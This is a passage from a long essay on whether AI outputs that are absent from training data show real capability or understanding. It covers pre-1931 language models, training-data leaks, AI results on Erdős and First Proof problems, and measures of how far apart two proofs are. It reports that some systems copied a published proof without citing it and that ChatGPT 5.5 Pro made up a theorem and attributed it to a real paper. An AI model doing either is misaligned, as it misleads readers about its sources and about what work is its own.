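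### Models trained only on old text

Defining a domain in language and deleting every example of it is hard, but a publication date provides a simple boundary. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter language model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, which includes code, using the same design and amount of computation.

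The researchers tested pairs of old-text and web-text models of different sizes on HumanEval, a set of problems that involve completing short Python functions. The prompt included other Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The old-text models did far worse than the web-text models but improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to examples in the prompt.

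In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie repeated the encoding line but changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues write that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

A search of text from before 1931 would find no near-duplicate of this answer, but the prompt contained one that differed by a single character. The model could copy that line without knowing any Python, and needed such knowledge only to make the right change. It also had a hundred attempts, so it could have succeeded partly by luck. If each attempt had a 2% chance of containing the right change, the model would solve the problem with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

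The mathematics was not new either. Old arithmetic books explain that subtraction undoes addition, and ciphers that shift the alphabet go back to Julius Caesar. Talkie's training data includes scientific journals as well as books, and it scored similarly to its twin on numeracy. The decoding problem is therefore OOD in its programming notation but not in the operation it requires. Researchers could find out how much the older mathematics contributed by deleting it from the training data and retraining the model, as others have done with grammatical constructions.

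Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the Python test. A Slashdot user called puzzled wrote in *pre-1931 vintage LLM can code Python* that the test "puts an end" to the idea that models only memorize. Sloan (2026) concludes in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* that talkie can't really learn Python, though a smart person from the 1930s could do so easily.

Sloan's reading fits the results better, but the failures do not show that a lack of code was the only obstacle. The twin's training text differs from talkie's in quality, style and subject matter as well as date. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from the raw output of conventional text-recognition software as from human transcriptions of the same old texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A modern model trained on web text with the code removed would better isolate the effect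 of code.

### Later text in the training data

Levine and colleagues describe models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction", but they found leaks in testing. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter model can produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

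Sources of such leaks include misdated documents and later additions to old books. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface from 1960. Modern Claude models are another source for the chat version of talkie, because the researchers used them to judge its answers and to hold practice conversations with it.

Leaks of later text into the training data cast more doubt on a model's successes than on its failures. If talkie wrote Python well, the reason could be that some Python had slipped into its training data. Its poor results suggest that it saw little or no modern code. A misdated text from the 1940s could not teach it Python, which first appeared in 1991. It would be much harder to keep out the answer to a question about 1930s science, because a single misdated textbook could contain it.

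Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, mostly library books, with a small share of Royal Society scientific papers. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishing details. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they allowed only answers built from the words of a historical source, apart from a short list of function words. They still used a modern model to write the instructions for the first 1,000 examples.

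They tested for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One test measures the probability a model assigns to the description of each event. Another uses questions about the event, and a correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests a leak. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to later events, while a modern model's results stayed comparatively flat. Talkie had also assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, in a test on nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times*, even though it had information about the United Nations. A drop in average probability therefore rules out a corpus full of modern text but not a small leak.

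TypewriterLM is also a fairly weak model. It scored 43.3% on an easier set of school science questions and 27.9% on a harder one, where guessing gives about 25%. Talkie scored 55.8% and 35.6%. If TypewriterLM fails at a modern task, it may be because the model is weak in general rather than because the task is far from its training data.

### Newer tests and models

*Chronologic* (2026) tested how well talkie represents the past. In free writing, talkie's chat version scored 87.7 for fidelity to the intended date, while Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, scored 13.8. The modern model scored higher on knowledge questions, 50.2 to 22.6.

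The same tests show that wording can be improbable for a model even when the model has trained on similar texts. Some modern models did worse than guessing when they had to choose authentic historical wording, because they assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers in a modern style. Their training data presumably includes many old books, but these are a small part of it.

Researchers have also started building date-limited models in other languages. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model whose developers used a language model to classify books by date. Mistakes in those dates would be another way for later text to get into the training data.

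In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie and its twin on the same examples of modern software engineering, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in software projects. The twin solved 5.75%, with a reported uncertainty of 1.04 points. Featherless' *talkie-1930-coder* (2026) lists 4.48% for talkie, with an uncertainty of 0.69 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

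The fine-tuning data may have taught both models most of what they could do, so comparing them doesn't show that text from before 1931 prepares a model for programming almost as well as the modern web. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained models from scratch only on records of coding agents at work. One with 905 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables, solved 34 of 91 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and one with 22.8 million solved 3. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the talkie experiment, because the tasks and training data differ, but they show that a model can learn to solve some SWE-bench Verified tasks without any general pre-training. Fine-tuning also exposed talkie to modern code, so its score afterward isn't evidence about a model that has never seen any.

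### What retraining adds to a search

A search measures how close the training data comes to a test item, but not how much performance depends on that data. Retraining without the data measures that dependence. CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches when retrained without the closest matches, but lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when retrained without the whole domain. No search result could have shown this difference.

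If accuracy stays the same after retraining without the deleted data, that data was not necessary, but the original model may still have used it. The original CLIP could have recognized some sketches from close matches in its training data, while the retrained model learned to recognize them in another way. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the smaller amount of data or a change in its quality, so the comparison model should be trained on an equally large set. The 2024 CLIP study did this, but talkie and its twin differ in too many ways for the gap between them to measure the effect of any one kind of text.

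Filtering a corpus by domain or date is easier than searching it for paraphrases, because the filter does not have to identify a particular source. But any documents the filter misses stay in the corpus.

The main obstacle is cost. Each CLIP model in the 2023 study took several days to train on eight high-end processors, and the results table required at least eight models. Small language models have become much more affordable to train. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens in 43 hours. The computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so at the same efficiency a model of talkie's size would cost about $13,000, and a pair for comparison about $27,000. Many research groups could afford that, but it covers only one deletion and one random seed. Researchers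 would have to train another model for each additional domain and for each repeat to check for chance differences between training runs.

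## Whether novelty is evidence of capability

An output with no copy, paraphrase or close relative in the training corpus is new, but its novelty alone doesn't show that the model can do anything useful. A string of random words or an image of random noise is almost certainly new too. Conversely, a model that always gets long division right has a useful capability, even though the method is centuries old.

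A correct solution to a novel problem is stronger evidence of capability because the model is less likely to have recited it. Suppose, for illustration, that a capable model would solve 60% of the problems in some field, published or not, while a model that can only recite stored solutions would solve 50% of the published problems and 1% of the unpublished ones. A correct solution to a published problem then favours capability over recitation by only 60 to 50, while a correct solution to an unpublished one favours it by 60 to 1. If the solution is wrong, the problem's novelty provides very little evidence of capability.

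### New phrases and creative phrases

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how well novelty tracks quality in fiction. They took 50 passages from *New Yorker* stories and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 passages from summaries of the same material. Professional writers then judged short expressions in each passage. An expression counted as creative if it made sense on its own, fitted its context and struck the writer as original. The researchers separately measured each expression's n-gram novelty, meaning how improbable it was given the word sequences in the models' training corpora.

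About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", from a small follow-up study, is an example of a new phrase that failed.

The 91% is weaker evidence against novelty than it sounds, because creativity was rare overall. Writers called an expression original in only 7% of their ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative, which would raise a 5% chance to about 9%. So n-gram novelty is real but weak evidence of creativity.

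About a quarter of the creative expressions scored below average on n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance from his partner. In the text by the two OLMo models, but not in the human passages, expressions with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to fit their context. Unusual wording from these models was therefore partly a sign of mistakes.

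### New problems, new answers and new methods

Novelty is easier to separate from quality in mathematics, because a proof is either correct or not. But "new" can describe the problem, the answer or the method.

| Example | Problem | Answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two random 20-digit numbers | New | New | Old |
| Furstenberg's 1955 proof that there are infinitely many primes | Old | Old | New |
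| The 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Old | New | New |

The kind of novelty that matters depends on the capability being tested. Someone who needs a model to multiply large numbers should test it on new numbers, but doesn't need it to use a new method. Someone who wants to know whether a model can solve problems mathematicians have been unable to solve needs to know whether its answer is new. A new method would be evidence that the model can also make progress where standard techniques fail.

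### Erdős problems listed as open

Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The label therefore rests on a reverse search that found nothing, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as any other such search.

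Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems in January 2026. One of them, Problem 397, turned out not to be novel, since it was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may or may not have seen a solution. Either way, the discovery lowers the estimate of the problem's difficulty, because it was set for school students to solve in a few hours.

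A literature search found no earlier solution to Erdős Problem 728. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by AI. GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The problem is to determine how large k = a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × k!, under a condition that excludes trivial cases. The proof shows that k can be close to any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many n. Setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k reduces the question to whether C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x.

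For m = 5, C(2m, m) is C(10, 5) = 252. With k = 2, C(7, 2) = 21 divides it. With k = 3, C(8, 3) = 56 does not, because 56 contains three factors of 2 and 252 contains only two. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. In binary, 5 is 101, and adding 101 to itself takes two carries, so 252 has two factors of 2. The proof therefore uses a counting argument to show that there are values of m that produce many carries in every small prime base at once, while none of the k numbers after m is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime.

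The answer was new, but the method was close to earlier work. Erdős and, later, Carl Pomerance had studied what divides C(2n, n), and Pomerance had also combined Kummer's theorem with the idea that digits behave as if they were random. The new proof differs mainly in letting k grow with n and using a more complicated divisor. After it appeared, Pomerance extended his earlier results to reach similar conclusions. The problem may have stayed open because few people with the right background had worked on it, rather than because it needed a new idea.

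Google DeepMind ran a broader test in early 2026, using Gemini to go through 700 of the conjectures listed as open. Gemini settled 13 of them, five with seemingly new solutions and eight by finding existing solutions in the literature. Liu credits the system with four autonomous solutions. The researchers also warned of unconscious plagiarism, in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data and nobody recognizes the source.

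Problems that current AI can solve may be especially likely to have been solved before, since they were probably within reach of mathematicians too. Suppose, based on the Gemini study, that 60% of such problems have an earlier solution. If a literature search finds 90% of those solutions, about 13% of the problems for which it finds nothing will still have been solved before. If it finds half, about 43% will.

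An easy problem can also remain open because nobody has tried it. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences and notes that most of them have probably received little attention. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence has no links or references.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. They gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem and required a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. The low scores show that "open Erdős problem" covers a huge range of difficulty, so the label alone is weak evidence of the capability needed to solve one.

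### First Proof's unpublished problems

Researchers can better control what a model could have seen by using problems whose solutions exist only in their authors' files. A group of mathematicians runs a project called First Proof on this principle. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test made up of ten such problems from ten areas of research. Each problem had come up in the contributors' own work and had a proof of at most eight pages that had never been public.

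The contributors could talk to AI systems about the problems only through a service that kept no data. They used this service to try several public models for up to 30 minutes per problem and kept only the problems that none of the models solved. The organizers discarded two candidate problems because the answer followed quickly from a result in the literature. Before the test, each contributor also explained in writing what was new about the human proof and how hard the problem was.

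The organizers ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from UCLA relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus, from Princeton, relied mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thirty expert referees then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees assessed each solution's correctness, novelty and use of citations. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

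| Problem | Systems that passed | Comments on the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | 3 of 4 | One close to the human solution, two missing citations to similar arguments |
| 2. Discrete geometry | 3 of 4 | Followed a published proof |
| 3. Discrete probability | 1 of 4 | Partly new, but missed a key connection |
| 4. Metric geometry | 0 of 4 | |
| 5. Stochastic equations | 1 of 4 | New approach |
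| 6. Lattice theory | 2 of 3 | One followed the human strategy |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | 4 of 4 | Similar counterexamples |
| 8. Matroids | 0 of 4 | |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | 3 of 4 | Three different answers, all unlike the human one |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 0 of 4 | |

Problem 2 shows that the solution to an unpublished problem can be essentially published already. A strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Moebius band. Richard Schwartz proved this in a paper published in 2025, after the question had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he replaced the paper strip with a surface made of triangles that stretch and shrink in prescribed ways. The number √3 stayed the same, but the published theorem did not apply directly.

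Three systems solved the problem by translating Schwartz's proof to the new setting. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places and reused its terminology ("T-patterns" and "bends") and its labels B, T, D and H without citing it. The UCLA solution reused the same labels and cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but only as background for the other half of the solution. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that many citations were missing and that "if it was a human, one might call it plagiarism" (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

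Recognizing the source changes what the result shows about capability. Schwartz had written beforehand that someone who did not know the published proof might work on the problem for years, while a good graduate student who knew it could solve the problem fairly quickly. The systems therefore showed roughly the ability of that student, which is still considerable. Momus failed at this step because it applied Schwartz's theorem unchanged to maps that the theorem does not cover. ProofCouncil went beyond the paper in the second half of its solution, using a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

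A search of the training data for the problem would have found no duplicate. The referees recognized the source because they knew the subject, and one of them was evidently Schwartz. Searching the training data for the source might not have been enough either, since the systems could download papers during the test.

On Problem 5, ProofCouncil used an approach that was new to the referees. The problem concerns an equation for heat flow with random noise and an added term that acts only where the temperature is exactly zero. The question is whether the system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The contributors had judged the added term too irregular for the classical methods and proved by other means that there is at most one equilibrium. Their proof took four to five weeks.

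ProofCouncil first proved an estimate that controls the irregular term. To do this, it used a known tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, in a different way than the contributors had. A classical argument was then enough to finish the proof. ProofCouncil also established a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

ProofCouncil's solution is strong evidence of capability, because it is hard to see where the system could have copied it from. The sewing lemma and the classical argument were both in the literature, but the hard part was finding an estimate that makes them work together. The solution is weaker evidence of reliability. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness used the same main model and failed. Each system was run only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to ProofCouncil's design and how much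 to luck.

On Problem 3, ProofCouncil used a new method but missed relevant existing work. The problem is to determine when a weighted sum of random zeros and ones reaches its average with at least a certain probability. ProofCouncil proved this for several families of cases, one of them apparently new, but did not identify its main criterion as an instance of a well-known conjecture. A partial result on that conjecture would have settled all sufficiently small probabilities at once, so a solver who knew the literature better would have proved more with a less original argument.

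Novelty can count against a model, as it does in Problem 4. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to a specific proposition in an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, and derived the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. The model had made it up, so a search for it would have found nothing.

Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that the systems did best on problems that resembled results in the literature. Persistence with known methods also helped. Abouzaid told Scientific American that in one case an AI carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had identified but found too tedious to pursue. Such a solution uses an old method to reach a new answer, and mathematicians would benefit from a system that could do this reliably.

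### The third batch

By October 2026, the best system could solve nearly all of a new set of unpublished problems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores from the organizers' full report: the academic harness MerLean solved four; Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five; and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

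The organizers count two more correct answers each for ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model than in the second batch. Part of the increase could come from the problems and the grading. Proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, and wrong answers could lose points. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore advises against pooling the two batches into a single success rate.

Referees scored attribution separately from correctness in the third batch. They judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Poor citations don't make a proof incorrect, but they make it hard for readers to tell which parts are the system's own. Anyone who wants to use these scores as evidence of originality still has to identify those parts.

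### Problems that had been open for decades

Some AI results answer questions that many mathematicians had worked on for a long time. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a construction from algebraic number theory. Liu writes that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal because the method is so novel. Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

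The training corpus could not have contained a published disproof, since none existed. The construction does use number fields and a Golod–Shafarevich argument, which were both already in the literature and so could have been in the corpus. Human mathematicians also build proofs out of known parts, but none had combined these into a disproof. The result is therefore very strong evidence that the model could find a useful combination that experts had missed.

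In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by another internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within days and repaired 14. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs.

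In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a personal trick of replacing a manifold (a curved space) with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. Sauer recognized the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems. Sauer was stunned by how far apart the problems were and still calls the solutions "deeply creative". Recognizing when someone else's trick applies in a distant field is a capability that a search for the trick's source would not reveal.

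Somebody may have an unpublished solution, or most of one, to a long-open problem. Liu recounts that when OpenAI released results on ten other open problems in August, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their unpublished work. This has not been established. But a private model's training corpus can include text that never appeared on the web, in which case neither a literature search nor the age of the problem would rule out a stored solution.

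The number of attempts also matters. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Terence Tao's objection that companies announce their successes but not their failures, which leaves the success rate unknown. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) similarly warns against treating its table of 50 AI-assisted claims about open problems as a count of problems solved. OpenAI did disclose that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems in October. The 63% that OpenAI counts as fully solved come to about 234 problems, or roughly 6% of those attempted. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but it also means that such a model will probably fail on any given one.

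In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Liu, the proof came as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Lean can check every step of a proof that long, but this doesn't show which of its ideas are new, and the proof is too long for anyone to find that out just by reading it.

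### Measuring how new a proof is

Some researchers have tried to grade the novelty of methods directly. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* with the proofs in Heath's edition. An AI judge sorted the differences, and two experts with mathematical training checked a sample to decide whether each AI proof took a different path, gave the same argument in more or less detail, or contained an error. The experts also checked every error the judge had reported and overturned three. In those cases, the judge had marked a proof as incomplete because it lacked a case that Heath covered but the proposition did not require. Comparing a proof with a single human proof can make a legitimate difference look like a mistake.

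Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, defines 19 measures of the distance between proofs and tries them on the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Three of the proofs use different methods:

- Euclid's proof multiplies the primes on any finite list and adds 1. The smallest prime factor of the result cannot be on the list.
- Goldbach's proof uses the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, no two of which share a prime factor. A finite list will run out of primes to divide them.
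- Furstenberg's proof defines a topology on the whole numbers, a notion of which sets are open, and derives a contradiction from a finite list.

Nikolaou also wrote a version of Euclid's proof that splits the argument into a lemma and a corollary. A good measure should give this version a score close to identical with the original, Goldbach's proof a somewhat similar score and Furstenberg's a very different one. The table shows similarity to Euclid's proof on three of the measures, where 1 means identical.

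| Measure | Euclid, reorganized | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits needed to turn one formal proof into the other | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.514 |
| Overlap in the results each proof depends on | 1.000 | 0.429 | 0.333 |
| How often both produce the same missing prime | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

Counting edits can't distinguish a reorganized version of Euclid's proof from a different argument, because both take about the same number of edits. String searches have the same weakness with paraphrases. Measuring the overlap in dependencies with Jaccard similarity ranks the proofs in the expected order.

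The last measure reverses that order. Given the list 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's proof produces 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211, a prime missing from the list. Furstenberg's proof also produces 211, while Goldbach's produces 17. Furstenberg's and Euclid's proofs agreed on all 1,024 lists that Nikolaou tried, so Furstenberg's method can compute the same numbers as Euclid's even though its concepts are new. This agreement depends on how one extracts a number from the topological argument, and an equally valid choice made the two proofs disagree. There may be no single answer to whether a method is new, and Nikolaou recommends reporting several measures.

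Nikolaou repeated the comparison in Lean with 19 proofs of three theorems. The overlap in dependencies again gave the expected order for each theorem, although Nikolaou alone had decided what order to expect. But a proof can look original on this measure because it cites its source instead of repeating it. One proof that looks very different from Euclid's shows that there are infinitely many primes by using the fact that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … over all primes grows without limit. Yet in Lean's main library, the proof of that fact relies, through a chain of nine steps, on the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which the library proves by Euclid's method.

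Nikolaou suggests detecting recalled proofs with a nearest-neighbour search that compares dependencies instead of wording. This could work when the training corpus contains a proof of the same theorem, but it would be much less useful when an old method is used to prove a new theorem. Dependency overlap averaged 0.58 between proofs of the same theorem and 0.50 between proofs of different theorems. These averages are close because nearly all proofs in Lean rely on the same basic results. None of the measures reliably detected a shared idea across theorems. Nikolaou proposes looking for the largest template that fits both proofs, but has not tested this. For now, finding Schwartz's argument in a solution to Problem 2, or Sauer's trick in an OpenAI manuscript, requires a reader who already knows the original.

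## Whether novelty is evidence of understanding

An answer that no training item resembles can be evidence of capability, but whether it is evidence of understanding depends on how understanding is defined. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) count a model as understanding a text if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it, so successful behaviour is enough. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour can never be enough, because two systems could respond identically in every possible situation but process information so differently that only one of them is intelligent. By intelligence Block means having thought or reason at all, but the argument applies equally to understanding.

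In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) look for something closer to an understanding of why things happen. They contrast Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses, with Newton, whose law of gravitation explains why they do.

Someone can understand a thing in one of these senses but not in another. A pupil who divides fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying may get every answer right and follow a fully general method, but have no idea why it works.

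### A machine that looks up every reply

Block imagines a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side always replies sensibly. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. The machine passes any test of conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

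A pure lookup table can only give replies it already contains. If a language model gives a correct answer that its training corpus lacks, then it is not a pure lookup table of that corpus, provided that the search for duplicates was good enough.

A lookup table for open-ended conversation would be far too large, so no search for duplicates is needed to rule it out. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block uses the table to refute a definition of intelligence, so he needs it only to be logically possible. Because nobody could build it, searching for duplicates matters mainly for narrower tests, such as a benchmark whose answers would fit in a corpus.

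A new answer could still come from many unintelligent processes other than copying. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, that imitates a psychiatrist. It turns "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" Because the program reuses the user's words, it can produce a reply that nobody has written before when someone types a new sentence.

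A new output can also come from somebody else's intelligence. In another of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. The game may be new, and a search of past games would not reveal that Jones is copying, but the grandmasters thought of every move. Similarly, a search of talkie's training data would miss the line of code that the model copied from its prompt.

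Philosophers dispute what the lookup machine proves. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Another reply defines intelligence as responding sensibly without needing a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this definition already sets a condition on the internal process. The argument from novelty also concerns internal process, since someone who cites a new answer as evidence of understanding, on the grounds that the model could not have stored it, is inferring process from behaviour.

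### More combinations than training items

Arora and Goyal offer a way to show, without searching the training data for each answer, that a model goes beyond stored answers. They assume that understanding any short text takes a random combination of basic skills, such as working out whom "they" refers to. A corpus may demonstrate every skill, but there are so many combinations that most cannot appear in it. A model that can handle even 10% of the combinations must then handle some it never saw.

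Suppose there are 1,000 skills. The number of ways to choose five of them is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 ≈ 8.25 trillion.

A corpus of 50 billion short texts that each demonstrate five skills covers at most 0.6% of the possible five-skill combinations. If a model succeeds on 30% of randomly chosen combinations, at most one in 50 of those successes could be due to a text with the same combination.

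The result depends heavily on how many skills each text demonstrates. A text with ten skills contains 252 combinations of five, so 50 billion such texts could in principle cover all 8.25 trillion combinations. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how often skills occur together.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) contains such an estimate. The researchers asked models to write a few sentences on a topic such as sewing or duelling that illustrated several skills at once, for example a metaphor, a red herring and a particular form of logical inference. For five skills the limit was four sentences, so at least one sentence had to illustrate two skills. In the hardest version of the test, which left out the most common skills, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of five-skill combinations and 8% of six-skill combinations. The researchers counted the best of three attempts and used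 GPT-4 itself as the grader, though they also checked samples by hand. GPT-4 is now old, but the calculation works for any model.

The researchers estimated that an average skill occurs in at most 1.44% of the sentences in a public web corpus and an average topic in at most 0.22%, and that the corpus has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences that combine five given skills with a given topic is

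0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07.

At most about 7% of the five-skill tasks have a precedent in the corpus. Since GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, at least 5 of those 12 percentage points came from new combinations of skills. For six skills, about 0.1% of the tasks have a precedent, so nearly all the successes were on new combinations.

Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills. But skills cluster in real texts, and a speech that contains one rhetorical device probably contains others. If five skills occurred together twice as often as independence predicts, 14% of the tasks could have a precedent, and the five-skill result would prove nothing. The six-skill result is much less vulnerable to this problem, because clustering would have to make those combinations about 80 times as common as independence predicts to account for every success.

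Even a perfect count of new combinations would not establish understanding. A program could store one sentence template for each of the 1,000 skills and one for each of the 499,500 pairs, all with a blank for the topic. It could then meet any five-skill request in four sentences by joining one pair template to three single-skill templates. About half a million templates would cover all 8.25 trillion combinations. The results would often be disjointed, and Yu and colleagues took off points for text that did not make sense, so GPT-4 was doing something better than this. But the count rules out only the storage of whole answers, not the use of stored parts and a rule for joining them.

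Arora and Goyal define understanding as success, so by their definition a model that succeeds needs no further test. Anyone who cares about the process still has to find out how the model combines the parts.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that language models perform "approximate retrieval" rather than reasoning. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored in it, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing and matching pieces of its training text. On this account, retrieval normally produces new text, so neither a search that finds no near-duplicates in the training data nor a count of possible combinations is evidence against the account.

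Kambhampati compares the problem to a job interview. Asking why manhole covers are round may have tested reasoning the first time, but now it mostly tests whether the candidate has practised old interview questions.

Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 planning problems from Blocks World, a standard task about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30% of them. The researchers then replaced the names of the objects and actions with unfamiliar ones, keeping the logical structure of the problems the same. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed, while ordinary planning programs could still solve the problems. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording, although people may also plan less well when actions have unfamiliar names.

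By the same logic, if a model did equally well after the renaming, that would be evidence against approximate retrieval. But Kambhampati also says that fine-tuning a model on planning problems merely turns planning into retrieval, much as people commit a procedure to memory. If any success after more training counts as better retrieval, no result could refute the theory.

In a fair test, researchers would state their predictions in advance. They could invent rules and names after a model's training had ended, then check whether its accuracy depended on how familiar the problem sounded or on how many steps the solution required. If familiarity made no difference, someone who attributes the model's answers to retrieval would have to say that it retrieves an abstract structure and fills in new content, which is hard to distinguish from applying a method.

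Kambhampati's experiments only go up to GPT-4. Some newer results fit the theory poorly, such as ProofCouncil's proof about heat flow, which used an approach new to its referees. Kambhampati accepts that models are good at producing ideas, and recommends pairing them with an external program that checks each idea. Such a program can guarantee that a proof is correct, but the proof still has to be found first.

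### An output as a sum over training examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proves a result that appears to support the retrieval view for nearly all modern AI models. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters that reduce its loss on the training examples. By the chain rule, each small step changes the output y for a new input x by an amount proportional to

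−Σ L′ᵢ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ).

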